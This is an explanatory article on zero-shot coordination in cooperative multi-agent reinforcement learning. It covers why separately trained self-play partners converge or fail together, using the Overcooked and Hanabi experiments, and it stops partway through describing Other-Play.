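# Why self-play partners converge to similar strategies, and how diversity methods try to prevent it

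## What is self-play in cooperative games, and what would it mean for partners to differ?

Self-play trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself or with other agents that learn alongside it. The agents play a game many thousands of times, and a learning algorithm makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. Self-play has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than any human. Researchers also use it for cooperative games, where all players share one score, but an agent that plays these games very well with its own copies often plays badly with anyone else.

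One remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. Human partners are slow and costly to recruit, so researchers usually create artificial ones by repeating self-play from different random starting points. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that these partners may lack distinct high-level behaviours, often sharing one strategy and differing only in detail. Several methods try to make them differ more, and judging those methods requires a clear idea of what counts as a difference.

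### Games with a shared reward

In a common-reward game, every player receives the same reward, so nobody can gain at a teammate's expense. At each time step, each player observes some or all of the current state and chooses an action. The actions together determine the next state and the team's reward. A policy is the rule a player uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Running two policies together produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

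The standard measure of how well policies A and B play together is their expected return:

J(A, B) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the team's rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the trajectories that A and B produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the two positions in the game differ, A takes the first and B the second. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest J by changing both policies.

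A best response to a policy B is a policy A that maximises J(A, B), the score A and B get together. When self-play succeeds, each member of the pair is a best response to the other, but we can't infer from this how well either would score with a third policy.

This hardly matters in two-player zero-sum games such as chess or two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that optimal policies in these games are interchangeable. An opponent who departs from optimal play only helps the agent. In a cooperative game, however, a teammate who does something unexpected can ruin the result for both. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of two robots heading towards each other, which avoid a collision if both swerve left or both swerve right. Self-play will settle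 on one of the two at random, so robots from separate training runs will crash half the time.

Swerving left is a convention, one of several workable ways to solve a coordination problem. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) follows him in describing a convention as a self-sustaining regularity. Neither robot gains by abandoning the rule alone, though a rule of swerving right would have worked just as well.

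Researchers test whether agents depend on such rules by using cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs and measure the joint score. If one run yields the pair (A₁, A₂) and another yields (B₁, B₂), the cross-play score is the average of J(A₁, B₂) and J(B₁, A₂). The self-play/cross-play gap is how much the score falls when agents play with partners from other runs.

Cross-play became a common test through work on zero-shot coordination. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without conferring and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play pairs settle on one of the nine and earn the full point. Players from separate runs match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is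 the only one that can be told apart from the others without labels, so two strangers who both reason this way will pull it and earn 0.9.

That solution assumes that the stranger also prepared for strangers. Ad hoc teamwork, a neighbouring field, does not assume this, which changes the best choice. Partners trained by ordinary self-play never pull the 0.9 lever, so the best an agent can do with them is choose at random among the other nine, as Treutlein and colleagues observe. More recent work, such as *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), covers both cases by using "zero-shot coordination" broadly to mean working well with a partner never met in training, with no further training.

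### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from two games. One is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid, and both can see all of it. They try to serve as many soups as possible in an episode of 400 time steps. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot and wait 20 steps for it to cook. They then scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the tile in front. The cooks cannot stand on the same tile (instructions for human players in *CooT*, 2025), so they block each other in narrow passages.

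Later experiments reuse five kitchens from Carroll and colleagues. Cramped Room is a small shared space where the main difficulty is bumping into one's partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to what one of the jobs needs. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must travel between opposite corners without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, the equipment is divided so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around it. Some researchers change the details. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses tomatoes and 540-step episodes, and it reports deliveries rather than points, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of Carroll and colleagues.

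Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for artificial agents. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player does one of three things:

- gives a hint, which names a colour or a number and points out every card in a teammate's hand that matches it, at the cost of one of eight shared tokens;
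- discards a card, which recovers a token;
- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit on a stack.

Each card on a stack is worth one point, up to a maximum of 25. A team that loses all three lives scores zero under the published rules, though Hu and colleagues let it keep the points it had earned.

The tokens allow at most 29 hints in a game, too few to fully identify all 25 cards the team needs. Players therefore read more into a hint than its literal meaning. A player told that one of their cards is red may infer that it is safe to play, since a teammate would have had little other reason to mention it. Agents in self-play develop their own interpretations, which can be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another training run took the same hint to mean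 "play your second card". Such agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with partners from other runs.

### Three pairs in one kitchen

Agents from separate runs can differ in ways that matter much less than this. For example, three runs of self-play in an Overcooked kitchen with a central island and room for two cooks to pass would produce three pairs of agents.

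In pair A, cook 1 carries onions to the pot, cook 2 fetches dishes and serves, and both walk around the top of the island. Pair B divides the work the same way, but its cooks walk around the bottom. Pair C swaps the two cooks' jobs. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) uses a similar kitchen to illustrate the contrast between A and B.

The scores below are illustrative and come from no experiment. Each soup is worth 20 points.

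| | Cook 2 from A | Cook 2 from B | Cook 2 from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook 1 from A | 200 | 180 | 0 |
| Cook 1 from B | 180 | 200 | 0 |
| Cook 1 from C | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The diagonal cells show self-play scores, and the other six show cross-play scores. Self-play averages 200 and cross-play averages 60, a gap of 140 points, but the cross-play scores are sharply divided. Cooks from A and B work together almost as well as with their own partners, losing perhaps one soup because they sometimes meet at a corner. When cook 1 from A is paired with cook 2 from C, both carry onions, the pot fills, and nobody brings a dish. In the opposite pairing, both cooks hold dishes and the pot stays empty.

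A and B have a low-level difference, meaning a difference in movements, timing or single actions that need not change what a partner should do. A partner for cook 2 from either pair should carry onions. A and C have a strategic difference, meaning a difference in convention that does change what a partner should do. Cook 2 from C needs a partner who serves. In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) call differences between teammates superficial if a single best response can deal with all of them optimally. The difference behind the missing 20 points between A and B is superficial in this sense if an onion carrier who gives way at corners could score 200 with both.

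Diversity measures based only on trajectories do not distinguish partners who take different routes from partners who divide the work differently. Jensen-Shannon divergence, for instance, measures how far several probability distributions lie from their average, and applied to trajectories it could rate A and B as very far apart. Teiletche and colleagues stress that this rating would be correct, since the routes do differ. But someone who builds a set of partners by maximising such a measure can end up with partners who take many different routes and still all divide the work the same way.

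Cross-play scores come closer to capturing this distinction. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) group partners using the sum of a pair of runs' two cross-play scores divided by the sum of their self-play scores. This ratio is 360/400, or 0.9, for A and B, and 0 for A and C.

Still, a low cross-play score does not prove that partners differ strategically. Suppose that cook 1 from A has never seen anyone come round the bottom of the island and stops moving when it happens. The score with B then collapses even though the jobs fit together perfectly. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible causes of a gap between self-play and cross-play scores: poorly trained agents, good agents that break down in unfamiliar situations, and incompatible conventions. Fukushima and Puphal remark that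 a drop in score after swapping partners shows that a convention existed but not what it was. Given the other two causes, the drop may not even show that a convention existed. High scores can mislead too, because an adaptable cook could take whichever job is free and so score well with both A and C. Partners differ strategically if they call for different best responses, and cross-play is only indirect evidence of that. Wang and colleagues therefore choose their test partners by comparing approximate best responses, having found that different partners may call for similar ones.

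### Building partners, then training against them

The most common approach to zero-shot coordination has two stages. The first builds a partner population, the set of agents that will serve as training partners. In the second stage these partners stop learning, and a new agent, the cooperator, trains with them. With K partners P₁ to P_K, the usual aim is to find the cooperator C that maximises the average score:

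(1/K) × [J(C, P₁) + J(C, P₂) + … + J(C, P_K)]

The cooperator is a best response to the population as a whole. Strouse and colleagues built their population from 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting values, and earlier saved versions of each. Since the partners no longer change, the cooperator has to adapt to them. Researchers then test it with held-out partners, which were not used in training.

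A good cooperator watches its partner during an episode and adjusts, carrying onions for one partner and serving for another. Training encourages this only if adjusting scores more with the training population than a fixed policy does. For example, a cooperator playing cook 1 might train with cook 2 from A and cook 2 from B. The policy "always carry onions, and give way at corners" scores 200 points with both, so the cooperator has nothing left to learn. The same policy scores zero with cook 2 from C. Adding fifty more partners like those from A and B to the population, each with its own route, would not change that.

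The proportion of each kind of partner also matters. If nine partners out of ten serve and the tenth carries onions, the same rigid policy still averages 180 points out of a possible 200, so the cooperator has little incentive to learn to tell the partners apart. Teiletche and colleagues train the cooperator more often with partners it does badly with, so that it doesn't neglect them.

Ideally the population would contain at least one partner for every response that a stranger might require. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, formalise this as a minimum coverage set. Such a set of policies includes a best response to every possible partner, and would no longer do so if any member were removed. If the three pairs above were the only possibilities, the set for cook 1 would have two members, one that carries onions and one that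 serves. In a real game nobody knows the set in advance, and the strangers may include people who are unskilled or have their own preferences. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* reports that leaving the less-trained partners out of the population more than halved deliveries with a model of human play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cooperator that ignored a human partner's efforts to make tomato soup and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

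A cooperator that never trained with a partner like cook 2 from C had no reason to learn to serve. Repeating self-play with new random starting values gives no control over which conventions turn up, so thirty-two runs could all produce versions of pair A. Even a varied population does not guarantee an adaptable cooperator. Ni and colleagues argue that a single policy trained on many partners may learn a fixed compromise that does tolerably with most of them.

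## Why do separately trained partners often end up with the same strategy?

Thirty-two runs of self-play could all produce versions of pair A for several reasons. Self-play does not reward a run for differing from other runs, so some runs will repeat a strategy by chance. Learning algorithms also reach some strategies much more often than others, and some tasks have only one or two strategies that score well. When agents train together rather than in separate runs, they also adapt to one another until they play alike. The cause matters because extra runs soon make up for chance repeats but do little to uncover a strategy that learning almost never reaches.

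### Repeats by chance

Each self-play run trains a policy A to maximise J(A, A), the score A earns with a copy of itself. This objective doesn't include other runs, so if two strategies score equally well, it doesn't favour the one that earlier runs missed. Strouse and colleagues rely on separate runs to break such ties differently, and they often will. But finding a strategy in one run doesn't make later runs less likely to find it again, so duplicates are likely.

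Teiletche and colleagues measured how often separately trained partners end up with the same strategy in a simple meeting game. Two agents move around an open space with four equally good landmarks, and the team earns 2 points only if both end up at the same one. The researchers built five populations of four policies each, with different random starting values for every policy. They paired each policy with itself for 20 episodes and recorded where the two agents met. Seven of the twenty policies sometimes used a second landmark, so the researchers counted only each policy's most frequent landmark.

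The first population covered all four landmarks, and the next three covered three each. In the fifth, all four policies met at the western landmark. The average was 2.8 landmarks per population. Teiletche and colleagues present these results as an example of self-play populations collapsing to a few conventions.

Chance alone predicts almost the same number, however. Suppose that every policy settles on one of the four landmarks independently and with equal probability. All four policies then miss any particular landmark with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32. The expected number of landmarks covered is

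4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) = 2.73

The individual populations also look much as they should under independent choice:

| Landmarks covered by four policies | Probability under independent, equal choice | Populations observed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 32.8% | 0 |
| 3 | 56.3% | 3 |
| 4 | 9.4% | 1 |

Only the population that always met in the west is mildly surprising. If every policy were equally likely to choose each landmark, the probability that all the policies in at least one of the five populations would choose the same one is about 8%. Across all twenty policies, seven preferred west, six south, four east and three north, compared with an expected five each. Twenty policies are too few to rule out a slight preference for one landmark, but these counts give no reason to suspect one.

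More runs would fix this. Eight policies should cover 3.6 landmarks on average, and thirty-two should cover nearly all of them. Similarly, thirty-two independent runs should find an average of 8.8 of the nine equal levers in Hu and colleagues' game.

Other experiments confirm that separate runs can reach different conventions when a task offers several equally good ones. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) reports that self-play could converge to incompatible conventions in all three games tested, including one about traffic and one that combined navigation with communication. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues used a foraging game with two goals, in which two agents must reach the same goal and stay there. Self-play agents trained on many different goal positions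 coped well with new positions but scored lower with partners from other runs. The researchers take this as a sign that each run had formed its own conventions.

### Strategies that learning reaches more often

In most games the strategies are not interchangeable in this way, and a run may be far more likely to end at one than at another. Researchers describe this with basins of attraction. An equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) notes that a basin's relative size can be interpreted as the likelihood of reaching its equilibrium.

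If a run reaches some strategy with probability p, then K independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1%, 32 runs all miss it 72% of the time, and a researcher would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

A strategy with a larger basin isn't necessarily better. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters choose at the same time between a stag and a hare. If both choose the stag, each gets 4, and if both choose the hare, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the one who hunts the hare gets 3 and the one who hunts the stag gets −10. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt the hare. Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, the hunters can get different rewards, but both do best when they hunt the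 stag together.

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) explain why learners often miss the better equilibrium. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts the stag. With Tang and colleagues' payoffs, hunting the stag earns 4p − 10(1 − p) on average and hunting the hare earns 3p + (1 − p), so the stag is better only if p exceeds 11/12. Early in training, partners act roughly at random and rarely meet this threshold, so an agent learns to hunt the hare more often. That lowers p for its partner, who then has even less reason to hunt the stag.

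If each agent's initial probability of hunting the stag is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, both agents start below the threshold 84% of the time and then learn to hunt the hare. Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of reaching the stag equilibrium, which for these payoffs is the remaining 16%. If the penalty for hunting alone were 100 instead of 10, the bound would be 2%. They also trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, using ten random seeds for each of four penalties between 5 and 100. The agents rarely learned to hunt the stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

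The same thing happens when players share one reward. The climbing game, a standard test described in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), gives two players three actions each and pays the team as follows:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Player 1: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

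The best outcome is 11, when both choose A. But against a partner who acts at random, player 1 averages −6.3 with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C. C is also the best choice for player 2 at this stage. Once both lean towards C, player 2 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B, and player 1 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. They stop there because a player who tries A alone gets −30. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this path and calls the underlying problem relative overgeneralisation, in which a worse equilibrium attracts learners because its actions do better on average against an arbitrary partner.

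*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) compares three existing algorithms with one that gives less weight to bad outcomes a partner may have caused. Over 25 rounds of the climbing game, the existing algorithms scored 175, 175 and 150, or 7, 7 and 6 points per round. The optimistic algorithm scored 275, the maximum.

The study also includes a penalty game, in which two joint actions score 10 points, a safe one scores 2, and mixing up the two good ones incurs a penalty. With no penalty, all four algorithms earned 10 points per round. Nothing favours either good solution in that case, so separate runs can settle on different ones. With a penalty of 25 or more, the three existing algorithms earned only 2 points per round. Every run of these algorithms ended with the same safe action, even though teams that coordinate on either good solution never incur the penalty.

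Basins also depend on the learning algorithm. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues trained agents on a Stag Hunt from a 21-by-21 grid of starting points. An ordinary policy-gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts each policy in the direction that raises its reward, reached cooperation from 27.0% of those points. A method that also considers how an agent's behaviour will affect its partner's learning reached it from 42.6%. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves that, in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, updating gradually instead of all at once can increase the guaranteed size of one equilibrium's basin by half.

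If the training runs for a population differ only in their random seed, they all share the same rewards, algorithm and learning speed. Changing the seed changes the starting point, but not the size of each strategy's basin, which is the set of starting points that lead to that strategy. A strategy with a tiny basin therefore remains rare.

A strategy can also be easy to reach because many policies carry it out. In Blind Bandits, a small game designed by Sarkar and colleagues, random players get one outcome a quarter of the time and a rival outcome far less often. Standard training usually ends at the more common outcome. Intermediate rewards can similarly make one strategy easier to reach by reinforcing its first steps long before agents complete any strategy.

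### Overcooked policies that do not serve

Intermediate rewards probably explain much of what Teiletche and colleagues found in Overcooked. They again built five populations of four self-play policies, this time in one large room. In this version, players must start the pot themselves after loading it, and the team earns points for each subtask as well as for serving soup. The researchers paired every policy with itself and counted how often the two cooks performed each step.

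The right-hand column below shows what the shares would be if a pair made three-onion soups without wasting any steps.

| Step | Average share across 20 policies | Share for three-onion soups without waste |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an onion | 44% | 30% |
| Put an onion in the pot | 36% | 30% |
| Start the pot | 6% | 10% |
| Fetch a dish | 10% | 10% |
| Scoop the soup | 3% | 10% |
| Serve | 0% | 10% |

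Steps involving onions made up between 68% and 96% of the total for every pair, though the recipe alone would put the figure at 60%. Serving, the final step, rounds to 0% for all twenty policies, which is harder to explain. Eight of them never started a pot, and nine scooped up soup but failed to deliver it.

The Overcooked policies share a strong bias that independent choice among equally likely strategies would not produce. If even one run in seven led to a pair that served soup, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no such pair in twenty runs. The landmark policies differed about as much as random choice would produce.

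It is less clear what the bias implies about strategies. A pair that never serves has not solved the task, so the policies may be poorly trained. Ordinary self-play can do better in other kitchens. Sarkar and colleagues' self-play agents served an average of 4.36 dishes in Cramped Room and 3.47 in Coordination Ring. This kitchen is not too hard either, since the cooperators that Teiletche and colleagues trained with the twenty policies as partners served 5.55 soups per episode alongside a scripted partner that loaded and started the pots.

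The policies may also have learned to collect subtask points instead of serving soup. The same cooperators scored 12 with a scripted partner that only filled pots, although neither player served anything. Fetching and loading onions come first in the recipe, so agents that begin by acting at random will find those rewards long before they discover the reward for serving soup. On this explanation, the subtask rewards led every run to the same unfinished strategy.

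The counts also combine both cooks' actions, so they cannot show who did what. Pairs A and C from the earlier example divide the work in opposite ways but would have identical shares. The counts are therefore good evidence that the twenty runs learned the same part of the recipe, and that a cooperator training with them would meet mostly onion loaders. They are weak evidence that competent pairs would converge on the same convention.

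Zhang and colleagues did find differences among their self-play agents in Overcooked. When an agent in Counter Circuit was holding an onion just below the right-hand pot and facing left, some policies preferred to move left, while others preferred to move up or use the pot. The researchers call these distinct conventions, but this is one choice in one situation. They did not test whether the difference changes what a partner should do, so it could be strategic or low-level.

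Fukushima and Puphal compared separate runs in more detail in Hanabi, using agents trained with off-belief learning. This method starts with agents that take hints literally, then trains several further levels, each of which interprets hints in light of the level before. For each type of situation, they measured how much more often players' cards succeeded than the literal content of the hints would predict, a margin they call the convention gap.

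In common situations, the five seeds at each level gave similar results, differing by only 3–9% of the gap. The large differences all came from situations that accounted for less than 1% of plays. In one of these, the gap ranged from 13.9 to 44.8 percentage points across seeds.

These agents share a strategy and differ in detail, but they are not typical of self-play. Off-belief learning gives every run the same literal starting point, which should make agreement more likely. The scores of Hu and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents fell sharply when they switched partners, so those agents clearly did not share their main conventions. How far separate runs converge in Hanabi evidently depends on how the agents train.

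### Tasks with few good strategies

Sometimes separate runs produce the same strategy because the task allows few alternatives. In Forced Coordination, the kitchen layout largely determines which cook does which job. A hundred runs would probably divide the work the same way, and this would not be a failure of training. Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores in some Overcooked layouts, as one would expect if those layouts allow only one sensible plan.

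Driving may be a similar case. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes cross-play tests between five driving policies from separate self-play runs. Their success rate and realism stayed within the range seen in self-play, so the policies did not depend on conventions peculiar to one run. One possible explanation is that lanes and directions of travel leave drivers fewer arbitrary choices than cooks have in an open kitchen. Alternatively, several driving styles might work but training nearly always reaches the same one, or the policies might adapt to whichever style they meet.

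High cross-play scores are not enough to tell whether runs agree because they share a bias or because there is no other good strategy. To show a shared bias, researchers have to find a good strategy that the runs missed. This is easy in the climbing game because the table lists every outcome, including the 11. In larger games, researchers need another way to search. Tang and colleagues trained agents with altered rewards and then tested them in the original games, where some of their strategies earned more than any that standard training had found. In those games, at least, the runs agreed because of the learning process, not because there were no alternatives.

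If no other high-scoring strategy exists, a researcher can add variety only by including lower-scoring partners. This may still be worthwhile, because strangers do not always play well. But the researcher must then decide which of the many inferior strategies a cooperator is likely to meet.

### Agents that train together

Partners that train with one another, rather than in separate runs, have a direct incentive to become alike. Suppose ten robots repeatedly meet in random pairs and score a point whenever both swerve to the same side. Six swerve left and four swerve right. A robot that swerves right matches three of the nine others, but would match six if it switched. Once it switches, the remaining three have even more to gain by switching. The group ends up with a single convention, even though left and right are equally good.

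Ten robots from separate self-play runs would all agree only once in 512 times. In the landmark game, four independent policies cover an average of 2.73 landmarks, but four policies trained as one another's partners would do best to all choose the same landmark.

Population play, in which a group of agents train as one another's partners, tends to produce agents much like those from self-play when everyone shares a reward. Strouse and colleagues attribute this to the pressure to maximize that reward, since an agent that kept a different convention would lower its own average score and that of every teammate it met.

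## If partners play alike, why do they fail when paired?

Researchers criticize self-play agents from separate runs for being too alike to serve as varied partners, and also for playing badly together. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) make both criticisms of a single example in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, describing the agents' conventions as both similar and incompatible.

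Two self-play agents can share a plan and still fail to carry it out together. Each agent practises only in the situations that it and its copy bring about, so it can get stuck when a partner follows the same plan by another route. Gessler and colleagues distinguish three causes of the gap between self-play and cross-play performance: this brittleness, poor training, and incompatible conventions. Only incompatible conventions require the partners' strategies to differ.

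### Poor training

A failed run lowers the cross-play average more than the self-play average. Suppose three of eight runs fail, and a pair scores 20 if both agents are competent and 0 otherwise. Self-play averages 12.5. Only 10 of the 28 possible pairings join two competent agents, so cross-play averages 7.1. The gap is more than 5 points even though the competent agents are perfectly compatible.

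In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers use as an alternative to Hanabi. They discarded 11 of the 22 versions of their training program for low self-play scores, but in one of the remaining versions, three of the eight runs still produced noticeably weaker agents. In Hanabi, Bard and colleagues found that about a third of 50 two-player runs of one algorithm got stuck below 15 points.

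Poor training is the easiest cause to rule out, because a poorly trained agent would also do badly in self-play. If an agent does well with a copy of itself but badly with other partners, the failure must have a different cause.

### Failure without a conflict

Gessler and colleagues designed the Button Game to show that competent agents can fail together even when they have nothing to disagree about. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees only the bulb and must name the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

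An even bulb always means a cat and an odd one always means a dog, so Alice cannot mislead Bob whichever button she presses. But when ten pairs were trained in self-play, each Bob learned to read only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. He did badly with Alices from other runs because they lit bulbs he had not learned to read. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

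The Alices differ only in which button they press. This is a low-level difference because the same Bob can respond optimally to all of them, but they still have poor cross-play scores.

Partners from different self-play pairs can fail together because each pair may have learned a different code. In the cat/dog game from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Bob tries to guess which animal Alice has seen. Alice can send the signal "on" or "off", but neither has a fixed meaning. She can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, and either player can end the game and take 1 point. Self-play pairs settle on a code and earn 10 points. If Alice is then paired with a Bob who learned the opposite code, she may use "on" for a cat while he takes it to mean a dog, and they lose 10. More practice would not help Bob here, because the same signal calls for opposite guesses with different partners. If he cannot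 tell which code a stranger uses, his best reply to a signal is to end the game and take the 1 point.

Overcooked agents are often brittle. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, Gessler and colleagues played with agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. When a human put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, though they could still have made soup. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) reports that none of the Overcooked agents it covers scored above 65% on tests where the right behaviour was unambiguous.

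### Starting episodes in unfamiliar states

To find out how much of the gap in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per kitchen in ordinary self-play and another ten with varied starting states. The second procedure has three steps:

1. Run episodes with every pairing of the ten policies and save every tenth state.
2. Train each policy in self-play, starting each episode from a saved state chosen at random.
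3. Empty the collection and repeat, for ten rounds in all.

The agents therefore practise in situations that an unfamiliar partner would cause, but they never train with one. Both groups trained for the same total number of steps, and each pairing played 500 test episodes.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
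| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

In the last three kitchens, some pairs of strangers trained by ordinary self-play did as well as agents paired with their own copies, while others failed almost completely. With varied starts, no pairing failed completely. The gap between self-play scores and scores with strangers nearly disappeared in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring it shrank by only 47 points, but this understates the improvement because self-play scores also rose. Pairs of strangers there went from earning 45% of the self-play score to 74%.

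The remaining gaps have several possible explanations. In Coordination Ring, some agents found a faster method and scored around 300 with their own copies, while others stayed near the old level. If a mixed pair can go only as fast as its slower member, that alone would produce a gap. Counter Circuit is larger than the other kitchens, so the saved states may still have omitted many that unfamiliar partners cause. Partners' strategies may also conflict. Gessler and colleagues suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies. For instance, cooks circling the ring in opposite directions would keep running into each other.

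Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the gap in Overcooked, and that the game is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. Their experiment is good evidence that practice in more states removes most of the gap, but weaker evidence that the original agents had no conflicting conventions, because such practice can also teach agents to recover from a conflict. For example, cook 1 from pair A and cook 2 from pair C both carried onions to a full pot. Agents that often start an episode in that position must learn in self-play that one of them should put down the onion and fetch a dish. They could then recover with an unfamiliar partner even if their usual jobs still clashed.

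The size of the gap also depends on how the agents train. Kang and colleagues ran ordinary self-play in the same kitchens and found much larger gaps. Scores fell from 253 to 187 in Cramped Room, from 287 to 41 in Coordination Ring, from 158 to 32 in Counter Circuit and from 200 to 10 in Forced Coordination. Forced Coordination leaves little choice of jobs, so a different division of work can hardly explain a fall of 190 points. More likely, the agents could not cope with small differences, such as a partner leaving an onion on another part of the counter.

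Brittleness and conflicting conventions can also occur together. Kang and colleagues tested four agents that start on the same square of a small grid and must reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and separate training runs settle on different ones. The agents scored 990 in self-play but only 77 in cross-play, although each could see everything. Four agents that each went to a random goal would cover 2.73 goals on average, which would earn about two-thirds of the maximum reward if the reward is proportional to the number of goals covered, as Kang and colleagues describe it. The cross-play score was only 8% of the self-play score, which suggests that the agents also failed when another agent did something unexpected.

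### Incompatible signals in Hanabi

Conflicting conventions are much easier to identify in Hanabi, because players depend on one another for information. The ten best agents from Bard and colleagues' 50 runs each scored at least 20 when playing with copies of themselves, which largely rules out poor training. When the researchers paired these agents with one another, scores dropped sharply, in some cases to almost zero.

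The agents had learned different codes. One used colour hints to tell its teammate that the fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another used different colours to say which card to play. As in the cat/dog game, the same signal calls for different actions from different partners.

Yet separate runs of another algorithm, Rainbow, learned nearly identical strategies in the same game. Rainbow agents mostly gave number hints, usually to mean that the teammate's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that the agents' very short memory limited them to few possible strategies, and that a long period of random play gave every run nearly the same starting point.

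Players can do well in Hanabi without any conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* reports agents that scored 20.92 by relying only on what hints literally reveal. The self-play agents that Hu and colleagues trained scored about 3 points higher than that with their own partners and about 18 points lower with others.

Gessler and colleagues built similar conflicts into OvercookedV2, their new version of the kitchen game. In one layout, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and the other has to prepare it. The first cook can press a button that displays the recipe, but doing so carries a penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by using a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. They scored 154 with their own partners. With strangers they scored −55, because the team loses points for a wrong dish. Varied starting states raised the score with strangers only to −17.

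The same treatment worked better in a layout where a cook shows the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot. There it raised cross-play scores from 36 to 112, compared with about 170 in self-play. Practice in more states seems to help more when an action has an obvious meaning than when partners have to agree on one.

### How Other-Play removes arbitrary codes

Hu and colleagues developed Other-Play to stop agents from relying on arbitrary labels. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, swapping red and blue throughout makes no difference to the game. Where self-play maximises J(A, B), Other-Play maximises

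E[J(A, φ(B))]

where φ is a symmetry chosen at random and φ(B) is policy B with its labels changed accordingly.

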